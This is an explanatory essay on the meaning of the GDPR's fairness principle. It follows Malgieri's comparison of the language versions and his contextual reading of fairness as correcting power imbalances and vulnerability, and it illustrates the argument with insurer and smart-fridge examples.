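# Gianclaudio Malgieri on the meaning of fairness in the GDPR

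## The undefined duty to process data fairly

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires those who process personal data to do so "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". The regulation, which has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018, does not define "fairly". In *The Concept of Fairness in the GDPR*, a paper presented in January 2020, the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri looked for the word's meaning in the regulation's official translations and in its legal context. Malgieri concluded that fairness obliges those who process data to correct harmful imbalances between themselves and the people whose data they process.

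Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a person who has been or could be identified, for instance by a name, a location or an online identifier. That person is the data subject. The controller is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A supermarket that runs a loyalty card scheme is a controller, and its cardholders are data subjects. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, including collecting, storing, combining, disclosing and erasing them.

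The duty to process data fairly is older than the GDPR. It appeared in the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981 and in the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR replaced. It is also in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which has the same legal rank as the EU treaties. Article 8(1) of the Charter gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. Article 8(2) says that such data "must be processed fairly for specified purposes" and requires the person's consent or some other legitimate basis in law. The official explanations, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) reproduces in *Article 8*, trace the provision to the convention and the directive. Article 8 also grants a right of access to one's data, but it doesn't use the word "transparent", so the Charter explicitly requires fairness but not transparency.

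### Two duties with instructions and one without

The rest of the GDPR treats the three duties in Article 5(1)(a) very unequally. Lawfulness has its own article, Article 6, under which processing is lawful only if it rests on at least one of six grounds: the data subject's consent, the performance of a contract, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. The last ground fails if the data subject's interests or rights override those of the controller or third party.

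Three articles set out the duty of transparency. Article 12 requires controllers to inform people concisely and in plain language. Articles 13 and 14 list what controllers must disclose, including who they are, why and on what legal ground they process the data, who will receive the data, and how long they will keep it. Controllers that make certain kinds of automated decisions must also give meaningful information about the logic involved.

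No article of the GDPR explains what fairness means. Article 4 defines 26 terms, including "filing system" and "enterprise", but not fairness. Elsewhere, the word "fair" usually appears with another word. Articles 13 and 14 list information that controllers must give people, and describe some of it as necessary for "fair and transparent processing", which is one reason some readers have taken fairness to mean little more than transparency. The recitals, which precede the articles and help to interpret them but are not binding on their own, suggest different meanings. Recital 60 links fair processing to telling people that the processing exists and what it is for. Under Recital 71, which concerns profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour), the controller should ensure fair and transparent processing by using appropriate statistical procedures, correcting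 inaccuracies and preventing discriminatory effects. A privacy notice cannot prevent discrimination, so in this recital at least, "fair and transparent processing" must involve more than providing information.

In *It’s just not fair! The ambiguity of GDPR fairness principle*, Maynard and Harrington, two lawyers at the firm Covington, found very little guidance in the regulation on when processing is fair, and quoted the *Oxford English Dictionary* instead. Its definition covers treating people equally or treating them reasonably. An insurer that charges higher-risk customers more, for example, may be treating its customers reasonably but not equally.

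The lack of a definition matters in practice because Article 5(2) requires the controller to comply with the principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. An organisation can show which of the six legal grounds it relies on and produce its privacy notice, but it is much less obvious how it should demonstrate fairness.

One candidate is the data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires a controller to study the likely effects of its plans before it begins any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly where it uses new technologies. The harms listed in recital 75 include discrimination, financial loss and other significant economic or social disadvantage. Kasirzadeh and Clifford (2021), in *Fairness and Data Protection Impact Assessments*, compare the procedure to an early warning system. The controller has to consider effects,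 but someone still has to decide which of them are unfair, and they point out that neither the legislation nor the case law had defined the principle of fairness.

### Following every rule and still seeming unfair

Procedural fairness depends on whether the controller took the right steps, such as informing people and having a legal ground, while substantive fairness depends on what the processing does to people. The two often go together, but a hypothetical case from *What does ‘fairness’ mean in (data protection) law?*, a tutorial at the 2020 ACM FAT* conference where Malgieri spoke, helps to show how they can diverge.

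A manufacturer is about to launch a smart fridge that tracks what a household eats. A large health insurer wants the data to personalise its premiums. It would charge customers more if they eat fatty food and reward those who buy premium organic products. The supermarket chain that sells those products charges exorbitant prices and has branches only in affluent neighbourhoods.

In the original case the manufacturer wants to make this feature compulsory, which raises a problem with consent. But it could make the feature optional, ask for explicit and separate consent, explain in plain language how the fridge data will affect the premium, keep the data accurate and secure, and let any customer ask a human to review the result. A lawyer might still dispute whether consent is free when a cheaper policy depends on it, but that dispute is about lawfulness. Even if the company won it, lower-income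 families would tend to pay more for health insurance, partly because of where they live and what they can afford to eat.

Not everyone will think that unfair. Insurers routinely price by risk, and a customer who eats carefully may resent subsidising one who doesn't. Procedural fairness cannot settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept that the company took every required step. If the GDPR can help resolve it, it can do so only through a substantive reading of "fairly".

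Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *Substantive fairness in the GDPR*, argue that the principle covers substantive as well as procedural fairness. They reason that some processing remains unfair even after the controller has complied with all the procedural rules, and that data subjects would lack effective protection if fairness ended there. A sceptic could reply, with some force, that insurance law, consumer law and discrimination law exist to deal with bad outcomes, so data protection law need not. Answering that objection takes evidence of what "fairly" means in the GDPR, and not just an argument that a wider meaning would be useful.

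### What scholars held before 2020

Lawyers had written about the meaning of fairness before Malgieri, but less than the prominence of the word would suggest. In *Aims and Scope of Data Protection Laws* and the chapter that follows it, Bygrave (2002) surveyed the data protection statutes and international instruments of the time. He called fair and lawful processing the primary principle of the field because it "embraces and generates the other core principles", among them limits on the purposes of processing and on the amount of data collected. Later writers, including Kasirzadeh and Clifford, quote the phrase as a description of fairness alone. Bygrave applied it to fairness and lawfulness together, though he considered fairness less obvious and potentially broader than lawfulness.

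Bygrave doubted that anyone could define fairness exhaustively in the abstract, and expected general agreement about it to change over time. He still drew several requirements from it. Controllers must consider the interests and reasonable expectations of data subjects, which requires balance and proportionality, both in single operations and in the design of information systems. They must not collect data secretly or deceive people about the purpose of the processing. They may have to ask for consent again before reusing data in a way the person would not reasonably expect.

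Bygrave also argued that nobody should come under undue pressure to supply data. He thought it "arguably" followed that fairness gives people some protection against controllers that abuse a monopoly position. This is the part of his account closest to Malgieri's later conclusion. Very few instruments addressed the problem expressly. The most notable exception he gave was a German statute of 1997 that restricted online service providers from exploiting a monopoly to force users to consent to additional uses of their data. He also found some protection in the common rule that consent must be "freely given", but that rule is of little help when a powerful controller relies on a ground other than consent.

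If the limits on purpose and quantity both derive from fairness, it is also unclear whether a controller that respects them and the remaining principles has done everything fairness requires. In *Data protection and the role of fairness*, Clifford and Ausloos (2018) argued that fairness is distinct from the other principles and requires more than compliance with them. They observed that lawyers often call fairness a key tenet of data protection, although a precise understanding of its role "remains elusive". They divided it into procedural fairness and "fair balancing".

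In later work with Kasirzadeh, Clifford explained the division between procedural fairness and fair balancing. Procedural fairness requires the controller to be mindful of people's interests and capacities when it informs them, so it is closely tied to transparency. Fair balancing means weighing the rights and interests of data subjects to determine whether a processing operation is fair, and it focuses more on outcomes. Both apply before and during processing. For example, a shop may analyse its customers' purchases to detect fraud, relying on its legitimate interests as the legal ground. Before it starts, it must consider whether the customers' interests override its own, taking into account what customers can reasonably expect. If a customer later objects on grounds relating to his or her particular situation, the shop must show a compelling interest that outweighs the customer's.

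This was an advance because it found concern for outcomes in provisions that already bind controllers. But it did not settle what counts as fair. An insurer and a family on a low income could agree that their interests must be balanced fairly and still disagree about every fridge-based premium. Kasirzadeh and Clifford acknowledge that applying the GDPR's built-in checks does not remove the need to interpret what is fair in a specific context. Clifford and Ausloos ended by calling for more work on the contours of the principle.

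### Barcelona, January 2020

Malgieri contributed to that work at a conference where most participants would have understood "fairness" differently. The conference, then called FAT* (for fairness, accountability and transparency) and now FAccT, was in its third year and met in Europe for the first time. Its chairs set up separate selection committees for computer science, law, and the social sciences and humanities, but they described the programme as centred on computer science. Computer scientists commonly express fairness as a metric, a statistical test of whether an algorithm treats groups or individuals alike. For example, a lender might compare the rates at which its algorithm approves loans to men and to women. Such a test can be relevant to the GDPR's duty without being equivalent to it.

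The programme of ACM FAT* (2020) brought together the legal and technical meanings of fairness. The tutorial with the smart fridge, on 27 January, distinguished an explicit role for fairness, tied to transparency and data collection, from an implicit one, which concerns fair balancing and protection from abuse by controllers. Malgieri spoke the next afternoon, in the first of four sessions entitled "Fairness". The programme lists his paper under an earlier title, *What "Fairness" means? A linguistic and contextual interpretation from the GDPR*. Next to it is *Studying Up*, in which Barabas and colleagues proposed reorienting the study of algorithmic fairness around power. The same session included a paper on fair decisions from privacy-protected data and another on training fair models with very little data.

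Malgieri was then a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, whose research group LSTS announced the paper under its final title. He now works at Leiden University's centre for law and digital technologies.

In Barcelona, Malgieri asked what "fairly" requires in the GDPR beyond lawfulness and transparency. He drew on the surrounding law and on the wording of several official versions, which use a word closer to "loyalty". In *Scalable Fairness* (2025), he presents the 2020 paper as developing Clifford and Ausloos's argument towards a substantive fairness that depends on effects. The controller must still follow procedures in good faith, but must also consider people's expectations and the adverse impacts of the processing, especially on vulnerable individuals and groups. In a passage that Kasirzadeh and Clifford quote, he describes the aim as "the substantial mitigation of unfair imbalances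 that create situations of 'vulnerability'". On this reading, clear notices and valid consent forms would not be enough for the fridge manufacturer and the insurer. They would also have to examine whether families who depend on health cover, and have little choice about where they shop, bear the cost of the scheme, and if so, change it.

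## What the language versions show

The GDPR exists in 24 official languages, and all the versions have equal legal force, whatever language the drafters worked in. If the versions differ, lawyers have to compare them and cannot just choose the one they find clearest. This is why Malgieri examined the translations of "fairly".

### Why lawyers compare translations

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out the approach in 1969 in *Stauder*, a case about cheap butter for people on welfare benefits. The French and Italian versions of a European Commission decision required recipients to hand in an "individualised" coupon. The German and Dutch versions required the coupon to carry the recipient's name, and a German recipient objected that this violated his dignity. Bajčić (2020) recounts in *Linguistic Comparison within CJEU's Decision-Making* that the Court read all four versions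 together to find the author's intention and the aim of the measure, and decided that the coupon did not need to carry a name.

In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice explained when a national court of last resort may treat a question of EU law as too obvious to refer to it. The Court said that the language versions are equally authentic, so interpreting a provision involves comparing them. It added that EU law has its own terminology, and that a legal concept need not mean the same in EU law as in national law. National courts must also read every provision in context and in the light of EU law as a whole and its objectives.

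The Court seldom compares versions thoroughly. Bajčić examined 14 judgments from 2018 in which language differences arose and found that the Court compared versions in five, never covering every language. That count may be too high, because the study also cites one of the five, on anti-dumping duties, as a judgment that mentions the duty to compare without carrying it out. Earlier research by Baaij, which Bajčić cites, found that the Court compared versions in 4.2% of its preliminary rulings (answers to questions from national courts) between 1960 and 2010.

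The Court usually decides these cases by looking at the purpose of the rules. In one of the 2018 judgments, a German company wanted to stop a rival from selling a drink containing milk as "egg liqueur". The Spanish, English and French definitions gave a closed list of ingredients. The German one required only that the drink contain egg yolk, egg white and sugar or honey, while the Italian one called the ingredients "characteristic". The Court noted the differences, then read the definition restrictively because the rules aimed, among other things, to protect consumers and prevent deception.

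### Ten versions of one word

Article 5(1)(a) states the fairness principle twice, first in the rule itself and then as a noun in a short label ("lawfulness, fairness and transparency").

| Language | In the rule | In the label | Literal sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | fairly | fairness | justly, reasonably |
| German | nach Treu und Glauben | Verarbeitung nach Treu und Glauben | according to fidelity and faith (good faith) |
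| French | loyale | loyauté | loyal, honest |
| Italian | corretto | correttezza | correct, proper |
| Spanish | leal | lealtad | loyal, honest |
| Portuguese | leal | lealdade | loyal, honest |
| Dutch | behoorlijk | behoorlijkheid | proper, decent |
| Romanian | echitabil | echitate | equitable |
| Swedish | korrekt | korrekthet | correct |
| Greek | θεμιτή | αντικειμενικότητα | legitimate or fair; the label means "objectivity" |

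The words for "lawfully" correspond closely across these versions, unlike the words for "fairly". Some versions also use different words for fairness in the rule and in the label that follows it in the same sentence. The Greek Article 5 has a word meaning "legitimate" or "fair" in the rule and "objectivity" in the label. The Finnish Article 5 has "asianmukaisesti" (appropriately) in the rule and "kohtuullisuus" (reasonableness) in the label.

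Other versions translate "fair" differently from one provision to another. French has "loyal" in Article 5 but "équitable" in Article 13, on the information that controllers must give people. Portuguese likewise changes from "leal" to "equitativo". Spanish keeps "leal" in Article 13 but has "equitativo" in Article 6, where the French has "loyal". German replaces "Treu und Glauben" with the English loanword "fair" in Article 13 and in recital 71, the passage on profiling and discriminatory effects. Swedish has "korrekt" in Article 5 but "rättvis" (just) in recital 39.

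The French and Spanish versions change words in different places, while the English uses "fair" or "fairly" throughout. This pattern suggests that translators did not always choose the same equivalent for a broad English word, rather than that the drafters meant two different things, perhaps honest conduct in one place and a just result in the other. If the legislature had intended a distinction between loyal and equitable processing, the translations would probably draw it in the same places.

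Older legislation supports the same conclusion. The Dutch version of the 1995 Data Protection Directive required data processing to be "eerlijk" (honest, fair), and the Charter still uses that word, but the GDPR uses "behoorlijk". Apart from this change of word, nothing suggests that the Netherlands and Flanders acquired a different principle in 2018. The French wording was more stable. The *Loi Informatique et libertés* (2016), the French data protection act in its last form before the GDPR, already required controllers to collect and process data "de manière loyale et licite".

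Consumer law also translates the English "unfair" in different ways. The directive on unfair contract terms uses "abusives" in French and "missbräuchlich" (abusive) in German, while the directive on unfair commercial practices uses "déloyales" and "unlauter" (roughly, dishonest). Dutch uses "oneerlijk" in both. In German data protection law, "Treu und Glauben" translates "fairness" itself, but in the German version of the contract terms directive it translates "good faith", which is one part of the test for whether a term is unfair.

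### The Italian word

In his 2025 paper, Malgieri writes that several national versions translate fairness with a term for loyalty, and he gives "lealtà" as the Italian one. The Italian GDPR uses a different word. Article 5(1)(a), as reproduced by the Italian forum Omniavis, requires processing that is "lecito, corretto e trasparente", and its label includes "correttezza". The Italian data protection authority, Garante privacy, also uses "correttezza" in its summary of the principles, *Come trattare correttamente i dati*.

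The mistake is understandable because the Italian version of the Charter requires processing "secondo il principio di lealtà", and the 1995 directive used "lealmente". But Italy's 2003 privacy code required controllers to process data "secondo correttezza", so the GDPR's Italian version follows national usage. Italian lawyers had worked for years with one word in the directive and another in the code that implemented it, which is decent evidence that they treated the two as equivalent.

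Malgieri's broader point still holds, because the French, Spanish and Portuguese versions do use words related to loyalty. The EDPB (2021), which brings together the national data protection authorities, also calls the principle "lealdade" in the Portuguese version of its guidelines on data protection by design. But the Italian version of the GDPR supports a reading based on loyalty only indirectly, through the Charter and the old directive.

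### Four senses and the traditions behind them

Most of the words in the table fall into four groups: good faith in German; loyalty in French, Spanish and Portuguese; correctness or propriety in Italian, Swedish and Dutch; and equity in Romanian and in the second French and Portuguese terms. Neither Greek nor Danish, which uses "rimeligt" (reasonably), fits well into any of these groups.

A German lawyer would associate "Treu und Glauben" with section 242 of the Civil Code, under which a debtor must perform as good faith requires, taking account of customary practice. German courts have interpreted this section broadly. In November 1923, when inflation had made the mark worthless, the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, relied on it to hold that a debtor could not pay off a mortgage at its face value in marks. The court was correcting an outcome that neither party had foreseen,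 even though the debtor had deceived nobody.

French law requires parties to negotiate, form and perform contracts in good faith, now under Article 1104 of the Civil Code, and lawyers commonly describe the resulting duty as one of loyalty. A party must not mislead the other or obstruct performance. "Équité" appears separately in Article 1194, which binds the parties to what equity, custom or the law adds to a contract, as well as to its express terms. In Italy, Article 1175 of the Civil Code requires debtors and creditors to behave "secondo le regole della correttezza", and Article 1375 requires good faith in performing contracts. Italian lawyers usually treat "correttezza" and good faith as aspects of one duty.

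The Dutch word, "behoorlijk", is more a term of public law. "Behoorlijk bestuur" means proper administration, and Dutch courts developed principles under that name to control how officials treat citizens. These include duties to give reasons and to weigh the interests at stake. A Dutch lawyer may therefore associate "behoorlijk" more readily with limits on a public authority than with honesty between traders.

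English law has no general duty of good faith in contracts. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords rejected a duty to negotiate in good faith as "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". English judges have preferred separate remedies for particular kinds of unfairness, such as misrepresentation or undue influence. They have implied duties of good faith into some long-term contracts, but they remain cautious. Yet when the House of Lords applied the EU's rules on unfair contract terms in 2001, Lord Bingham explained good faith as "fair and open dealing", connecting it with fairness as the German translation does.

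Malgieri describes loyalty and good faith as "conceptual twins" of fairness. The national laws partly support this, because the civil-law duties grew from the Roman idea of *bona fides* and all of them restrain a party from pressing its advantage too far. But under *CILFIT*, a lawyer cannot adopt any of these duties in full when interpreting the GDPR. A German judge cannot apply a century of case law on section 242 to a data controller, because the GDPR's "Treu und Glauben" is an EU concept and must mean the same in every member state.

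### Is fairness untranslatable?

Some writers think the difficulty lies in the English word. The American legal scholar George Fletcher argued in *Basic Concepts of Legal Thought* (1996) that "fairness" has no good equivalent in other European languages, and that German borrowed the word for this reason. The German text of the GDPR gives him some support, since it uses "fair" outside Article 5. Thomas Helbing, in his guide for practitioners, *Fairness (Article 5(1)(a) GDPR)*, prefers the English term to "Treu und Glauben" as a description of the principle. He takes the principle to be a general duty to consider the data subject's interests, which forbids controllers to abuse trust or use manipulative design.

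Helbing may be right about clarity, but a court cannot give the English version priority for being clearer, because all the language versions are equally authentic. Their equal status also weakens the claim that some meaning was lost in translation. If the EU enacted "loyauté" and "correttezza" as fully as "fairness", the principle is whatever all of them can express together, and the associations of the English word are only part of the evidence.

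### Loyalty in Europe and data loyalty in America

The French term "loyauté", translated back into English as "loyalty", can be compared with the duty of data loyalty that the law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog want US privacy statutes to impose. In a definition that Malgieri quotes, organisations should not process data or design technologies in ways that "conflict with the best interests of trusting parties". The duty has a negative side, which bans conflicts of interest, and a positive side, which includes transparency and makes attempted waivers invalid. It becomes stricter as people become more exposed to the organisation.

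Richards and Hartzog intend the duty of loyalty as an alternative to American "notice and consent", under which a company may do almost anything it has disclosed in a privacy policy that the user has accepted. Under a duty of loyalty, the user's acceptance would not excuse a betrayal, so the smart fridge company would have to show that passing customers' eating habits to an insurer did not conflict with their best interests.

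Malgieri finds "interesting convergences" between the American duty of data loyalty and European fairness, especially in their concern with unequal power. He also notes that fairness is already binding law, while data loyalty is mostly a suggestion to legislators. A larger difference is that a fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, must put the other person's interests first, which the GDPR doesn't generally require of controllers. A company that relies on its own legitimate interests may sometimes act against the person's best interests and still comply.

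The French word does not require a fiduciary reading either. "Concurrence déloyale" is the ordinary French legal term for unfair competition, and a business owes its rivals no allegiance. "Loyal" here means honest dealing between parties each pursuing their own advantage. "Loyalty" is a correct dictionary translation, but the English word suggests a devotion that the French legal term does not.

In *Reforming the EU's GDPR and AI Act*, a policy brief for the Martens Centre, a Brussels think tank, Czarnocki (2025) argues that the EU should make the stronger duty law by rebuilding the GDPR around Richards and Hartzog's idea. Anyone processing personal data would have to act in the best interests of the people the processing might affect, including people whose data the organisation does not hold. Existing principles such as data minimisation would become guides to what loyalty requires in a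 given case. The demands would increase with risk and with the organisation's power over data, and organisations posing little risk would face light rules or none. Czarnocki would then repeal the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but keep its prohibitions and transparency rules.

Czarnocki regards good faith as the continental counterpart of data loyalty but thinks the American version suits fiduciary relationships better. He thinks Malgieri's attempt to address vulnerability within the current GDPR is workable for an expert legal scholar but not for an "everyday lawyer". This is a fair practical objection to a principle that depends on comparing two dozen languages, but a duty to serve everyone's best interests may not be easier to apply. A small shop can probably tell whether it has misled a customer, but it may not know what is best for people outside its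 database whom its analysis could affect.

The proposal also implies that the words "loyauté", "lealtad" and "lealdade" do not already impose a duty of loyalty in the American sense, since the EU would have to amend the GDPR to create one.

### What a comparison of words can prove

Malgieri's reference list includes dictionary entries for "loyal" and "équitable" in French, "behoorlijk" and "eerlijk" in Dutch, and "leal" and "equitativo" in Spanish. Dictionaries are a reasonable place to start, but they mostly record ordinary usage. A general dictionary that defines "loyal" as faithful or honest may not cover what French courts expect of a contracting party, and no national dictionary can establish what the term means in EU law.

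The texts also contain errors. The EU published corrections to many language versions of the GDPR on 23 May 2018, two days before the regulation began to apply. Even the English version had an error in Article 37, which originally required certain controllers to appoint a data protection officer if their core activities involved large-scale processing of sensitive data "and" data on criminal convictions. The European data protection authorities advised organisations to read "and" as "or", because there was no policy reason to require both. The Greek "objectivity" may be another error, or a translator's attempt to capture impartiality, so it would be unwise to base a theory of fairness on it.

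Counting the language versions cannot settle the meaning either. In the table, three versions refer to loyalty and only one to equity, but Bajčić cites case law that allows no inference from the number of versions sharing a wording. Neither a single version nor a majority can override the rest. Scholars can also compare the versions selectively. One who favours a duty of honest conduct can stress "loyal" and "corretto", while one who cares about results can stress "echitabil" and the second French word.

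None of the ten language versions uses a word for equal treatment in Article 5(1)(a), so equal treatment, which is part of the English dictionary definition of fairness, cannot be the whole principle. None of the words simply means "informed" either, which makes it harder to reduce fairness to transparency. But most of them describe how a person behaves, which is a problem for a reading that depends on effects. An insurer can be honest, correct and loyal in the French sense and still leave poorer families with higher premiums. The German mortgage case shows that courts can extend a duty of good faith to outcomes, but it does not show that the EU legislature intended the GDPR's fairness duty to extend that far.

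Malgieri's best reply is that he never meant the comparison to decide the question alone. The title he used when he presented the paper in Barcelona described the interpretation as "linguistic and contextual", and *CILFIT* requires both. When the language versions differ, a court has to turn to the purpose and general scheme of the rules, as it did with the egg liqueur. Malgieri's conclusion that fairness means correcting imbalances of power therefore needs support from the rest of the GDPR and the law around it, because the translations permit that reading but do not require it.

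## From legal context to power imbalance and vulnerability

Malgieri drew on judgments of the Court of Justice, a Council of Europe treaty and EU consumer law for the contextual part of his argument.

### The Court, the convention and consumer law

In two of the judgments that Malgieri cites, fairness amounts to little more than a duty to inform. In *Bara* (2015), the Romanian tax authority had sent details of self-employed people's incomes to the national health insurance fund, which then demanded unpaid contributions. Nobody had told the people concerned about the transfer. The Court held that fair processing obliges a public body to inform people when it passes their data to another public body. It again linked fairness to informing people in *Deutsche Post* (2019), a dispute over a German customs office that wanted the tax numbers of a company's senior staff.

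The older legislation partly explains these rulings. The 1995 directive required fair and lawful processing but had no separate principle of transparency, so the Court had to derive a general duty of openness from fairness. The GDPR made transparency a separate principle, which leaves room for fairness to cover something else but doesn't prove that it does. The Court also decided *Deutsche Post* after the GDPR had begun to apply.

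*Google Spain* (2014) helps Malgieri more, because the case concerned the effect of search results on a person rather than a procedural failure by Google. A search for Mario Costeja González's name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. The notices were accurate and the newspaper had published them lawfully, but the Court held that he could ask Google to remove the links from searches for his name. It called for a fair balance between his rights and internet users' interest in finding the information, and said that the balance could depend on how sensitive the information was for his private life.

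However, when the Court called for a fair balance, it was applying the rules on legitimate interests, erasure and objection, not interpreting the word "fairly". It uses the same phrase wherever fundamental rights conflict. In *Promusicae* (2008), for instance, it had to balance copyright against the privacy of internet users whom a music industry group suspected of sharing files.

The modernised Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 2018 update of its 1981 treaty, brings fairness and balancing closer together. Article 5 requires processing to reflect a fair balance between all the interests concerned at every stage, and requires controllers to process data fairly and transparently. Kasirzadeh and Clifford report that Malgieri took this as confirmation that fairness has both a procedural side and a balancing side. But the convention is not EU law, and the two requirements are in separate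 paragraphs, so a sceptic could treat them as separate duties.

The word "imbalance" comes from consumer law. Under Article 3(1) of the 1993 Unfair Terms Directive, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes "a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations" to the consumer's detriment. Under Recital 42 of the GDPR, which refers to this directive, a declaration of consent that a controller drafts in advance should be clear and should not contain unfair terms.

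Malgieri describes the directive as the first to link unfairness to a significant imbalance of power. That overstates Article 3(1), where the imbalance lies in the contract's terms. The directive mentions bargaining strength only in its preamble, as a factor in assessing good faith. It also excludes the adequacy of the price from the test if the contract states the price in plain language. A health insurer that clearly explained a premium based on food purchases might therefore pass the consumer law test, however hard the premium was on poorer families.

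The GDPR refers to unequal positions more directly in recital 43, under which consent should not be a valid ground where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the controller, particularly if the controller is a public authority. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court added that a company's dominant market position is relevant to whether its users consent freely. Both show that power matters to consent, but not that it matters under every legal ground.

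### A balance judged by its effects

Malgieri concluded from this context that fairness means "a substantial balancing of interests among data controllers and data subjects" (quoted by Kasirzadeh and Clifford). "Substantial" here seems to mean "concerned with substance" rather than "large". The controller must actually reduce the unfair imbalances that make people vulnerable, not just comply formally.

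This conclusion is demanding, but the 2020 wording doesn't specify what a controller should do in practice. In his 2025 paper, Malgieri divided legal fairness into three components: following the applicable procedures without abusing them, respecting the other party's expectations, and assessing and reducing the adverse impact on that party.

Suppose a health insurer uses loyalty card data on its customers' supermarket purchases to set their premiums. Customers who buy plenty of fresh food pay less than the standard premium, and those who buy mostly processed food pay more.

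To follow the procedures, the insurer needs a legal ground, must explain what it does with the data and must observe the rules on automated decisions. If the purchases reveal illnesses, it must also meet the stricter conditions for health data. It must not abuse these rules either. An insurer that called the scheme optional but charged an unaffordable premium to anyone who declined would be abusing them, because customers who signed the consent forms would have given very little real consent.

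Cardholders expect a supermarket to record their purchases and send them coupons, but few would expect buying a birthday cake to affect their health insurance. A sentence in the loyalty scheme's terms may inform them of this use of their data, but that doesn't mean they would reasonably expect it. Malgieri argues that even implicit expectations count when a business deals with consumers. One such expectation might be that shopping for a sick neighbour won't raise your own premium.

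To assess the impact, the insurer has to find out who pays more and why. It may find that it has misjudged some people, such as a customer with diabetes who buys sugary drinks to treat low blood sugar. It may also find that its predictions are accurate but that the higher premiums fall mainly on people who work nights, live far from a decent shop or have little money. It could then keep the discount but drop the surcharge, limit the gap between the highest and lowest premiums, or offer an affordable tariff that uses no food data.

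The insurer's interest in pricing risk counts too, since fairness means balancing interests. On Malgieri's reading, the insurer may be able to keep food-based pricing, but it can't ignore the burden on the people least able to avoid it.

### Vulnerability in layers

The GDPR gives the insurer little help in identifying those customers. It mentions vulnerable people only in recital 75, which concerns risks and gives children as the only example. In *Vulnerable data subjects*, Malgieri and Niklas (2020) examined who else the term should cover. Listing vulnerable groups, such as asylum seekers or people with disabilities, may stigmatise their members and leave out others who need protection. But a definition that covers everyone would not help the people at greatest risk.

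Malgieri and Niklas resolve this problem by drawing on the bioethicist Florencia Luna, who describes vulnerability as a set of layers. These layers depend on a person's status, time and place, so they are not fixed. Everyone has some layers, but some people have more than others. One layer may also produce others, which Luna calls a cascade. For example, someone who develops a serious chronic illness may lose their job, then the health insurance that came with it, and end up dependent on whichever insurer will accept them.

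Luna assesses layers of vulnerability by how harmful their effects are and how likely they are to occur. Malgieri and Niklas noticed that the GDPR assesses risk in nearly the same way, by severity and likelihood, so a controller could examine these layers in its impact assessment. They also distinguish between vulnerability during processing and vulnerability to its outcomes. A child may not understand what they are agreeing to, while an adult patient may understand the consent form and still suffer more than most people if the hospital leaks the data. Better notices help the child much more than the patient. If no safeguard is adequate, Malgieri and Niklas think the controller should not process the data.

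The connection with power comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. Its guidance on impact assessments listed children, employees, patients, the elderly, asylum seekers and mentally ill people as vulnerable, and added any case of imbalance between the person's position and the controller's. Malgieri and Niklas infer that power imbalance is the main sign of vulnerability. This is nearly circular, because fairness is supposed to reduce the imbalances that create vulnerability, and one also recognises vulnerability by those imbalances. Luna's layers partly avoid the problem, because one can establish that a customer is poor, ill or without alternatives before asking how much power the insurer has.

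Malgieri and Niklas also draw on the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *Chapman v. the United Kingdom* (2001) that authorities should give special consideration to the needs of Gypsies as a vulnerable minority. In *Yordanova v. Bulgaria* (2012), it required authorities to consider the needs of a disadvantaged Roma community when judging whether an eviction was proportionate. Both cases arose under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, although Malgieri and Niklas write that the court has never used the notion of vulnerability under that article. The cases concerned people's homes and not their data, but the case law still supports the argument somewhat better than Malgieri and Niklas suggest.

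Malgieri extended the theory in the book *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law* (2023). According to Winau's *Book review* (2024), the book contrasts an "average" data subject, whom the law presumes to be rational and well informed, with one who is vulnerable in a particular context, and argues that the GDPR has room for both. Controllers should look for situations in which they probably process vulnerable people's data, but they need not diagnose each person. This limit is sensible because an insurer that tried to find out which customers were lonely or in debt would have to collect more intimate data.

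But Winau finds it unclear whether, under this limit, safeguards should apply to everyone in the situation, including people who are not vulnerable, and what a controller should do when different groups need different safeguards. The book also does not settle how much vulnerability makes a risk "high", the threshold for an impact assessment. It recommends that legislators define vulnerability and that regular guidelines fill in the detail, but Winau would have liked a concrete definition.

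### Duties that grow with dependence

*Scalable Fairness* describes the same relationship from the side of the stronger party. Malgieri defines a power imbalance as the exclusive or almost exclusive ability to satisfy or deny other people's fundamental needs and rights. He measures that power by how far the weaker party depends on the stronger one. The duties of fairness grow with this dependence, across five layers.

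| Layer of fairness | Other party | Dependence | What fairness requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | A stranger, such as another pedestrian | None | Do no harm |
| Good faith | A private person with whom one makes a contract | Mutual | Honour shared expectations |
| Fiduciary | A seller or professional | Low | Do not mislead, manipulate or discriminate |
| Dignity | A dominant company, such as a very large platform | High | Protect users' fundamental rights, including against third parties on the platform |
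| Social justice | The state | Very high | Actively enforce fundamental rights |

The paper's abstract describes only four layers. It starts with transactions between private individuals and applies "do no harm" to them, whereas the body of the paper has a separate layer for strangers.

Malgieri presents the model as a reorganisation of existing law. His evidence includes the *Draft Common Frame of Reference*, an academic draft of European private law rules that never became legislation. Under its rules, a term that private individuals have not negotiated is unfair only if it is part of one party's standard terms and puts the other at a significant disadvantage. When a business deals with a consumer, the significant disadvantage is enough. He also points out that EU law requires impact or risk assessments from controllers whose processing is high-risk, very large online platforms and certain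 users of high-risk AI systems, and infers that duties of fairness increase with power.

The inference from impact assessments is only partly convincing. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an assessment when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and even a weak controller can create such a risk. A start-up that analyses DNA for a few hundred customers may need an impact assessment even though those customers could easily go elsewhere. Power often increases risk, but the GDPR doesn't treat the two as the same.

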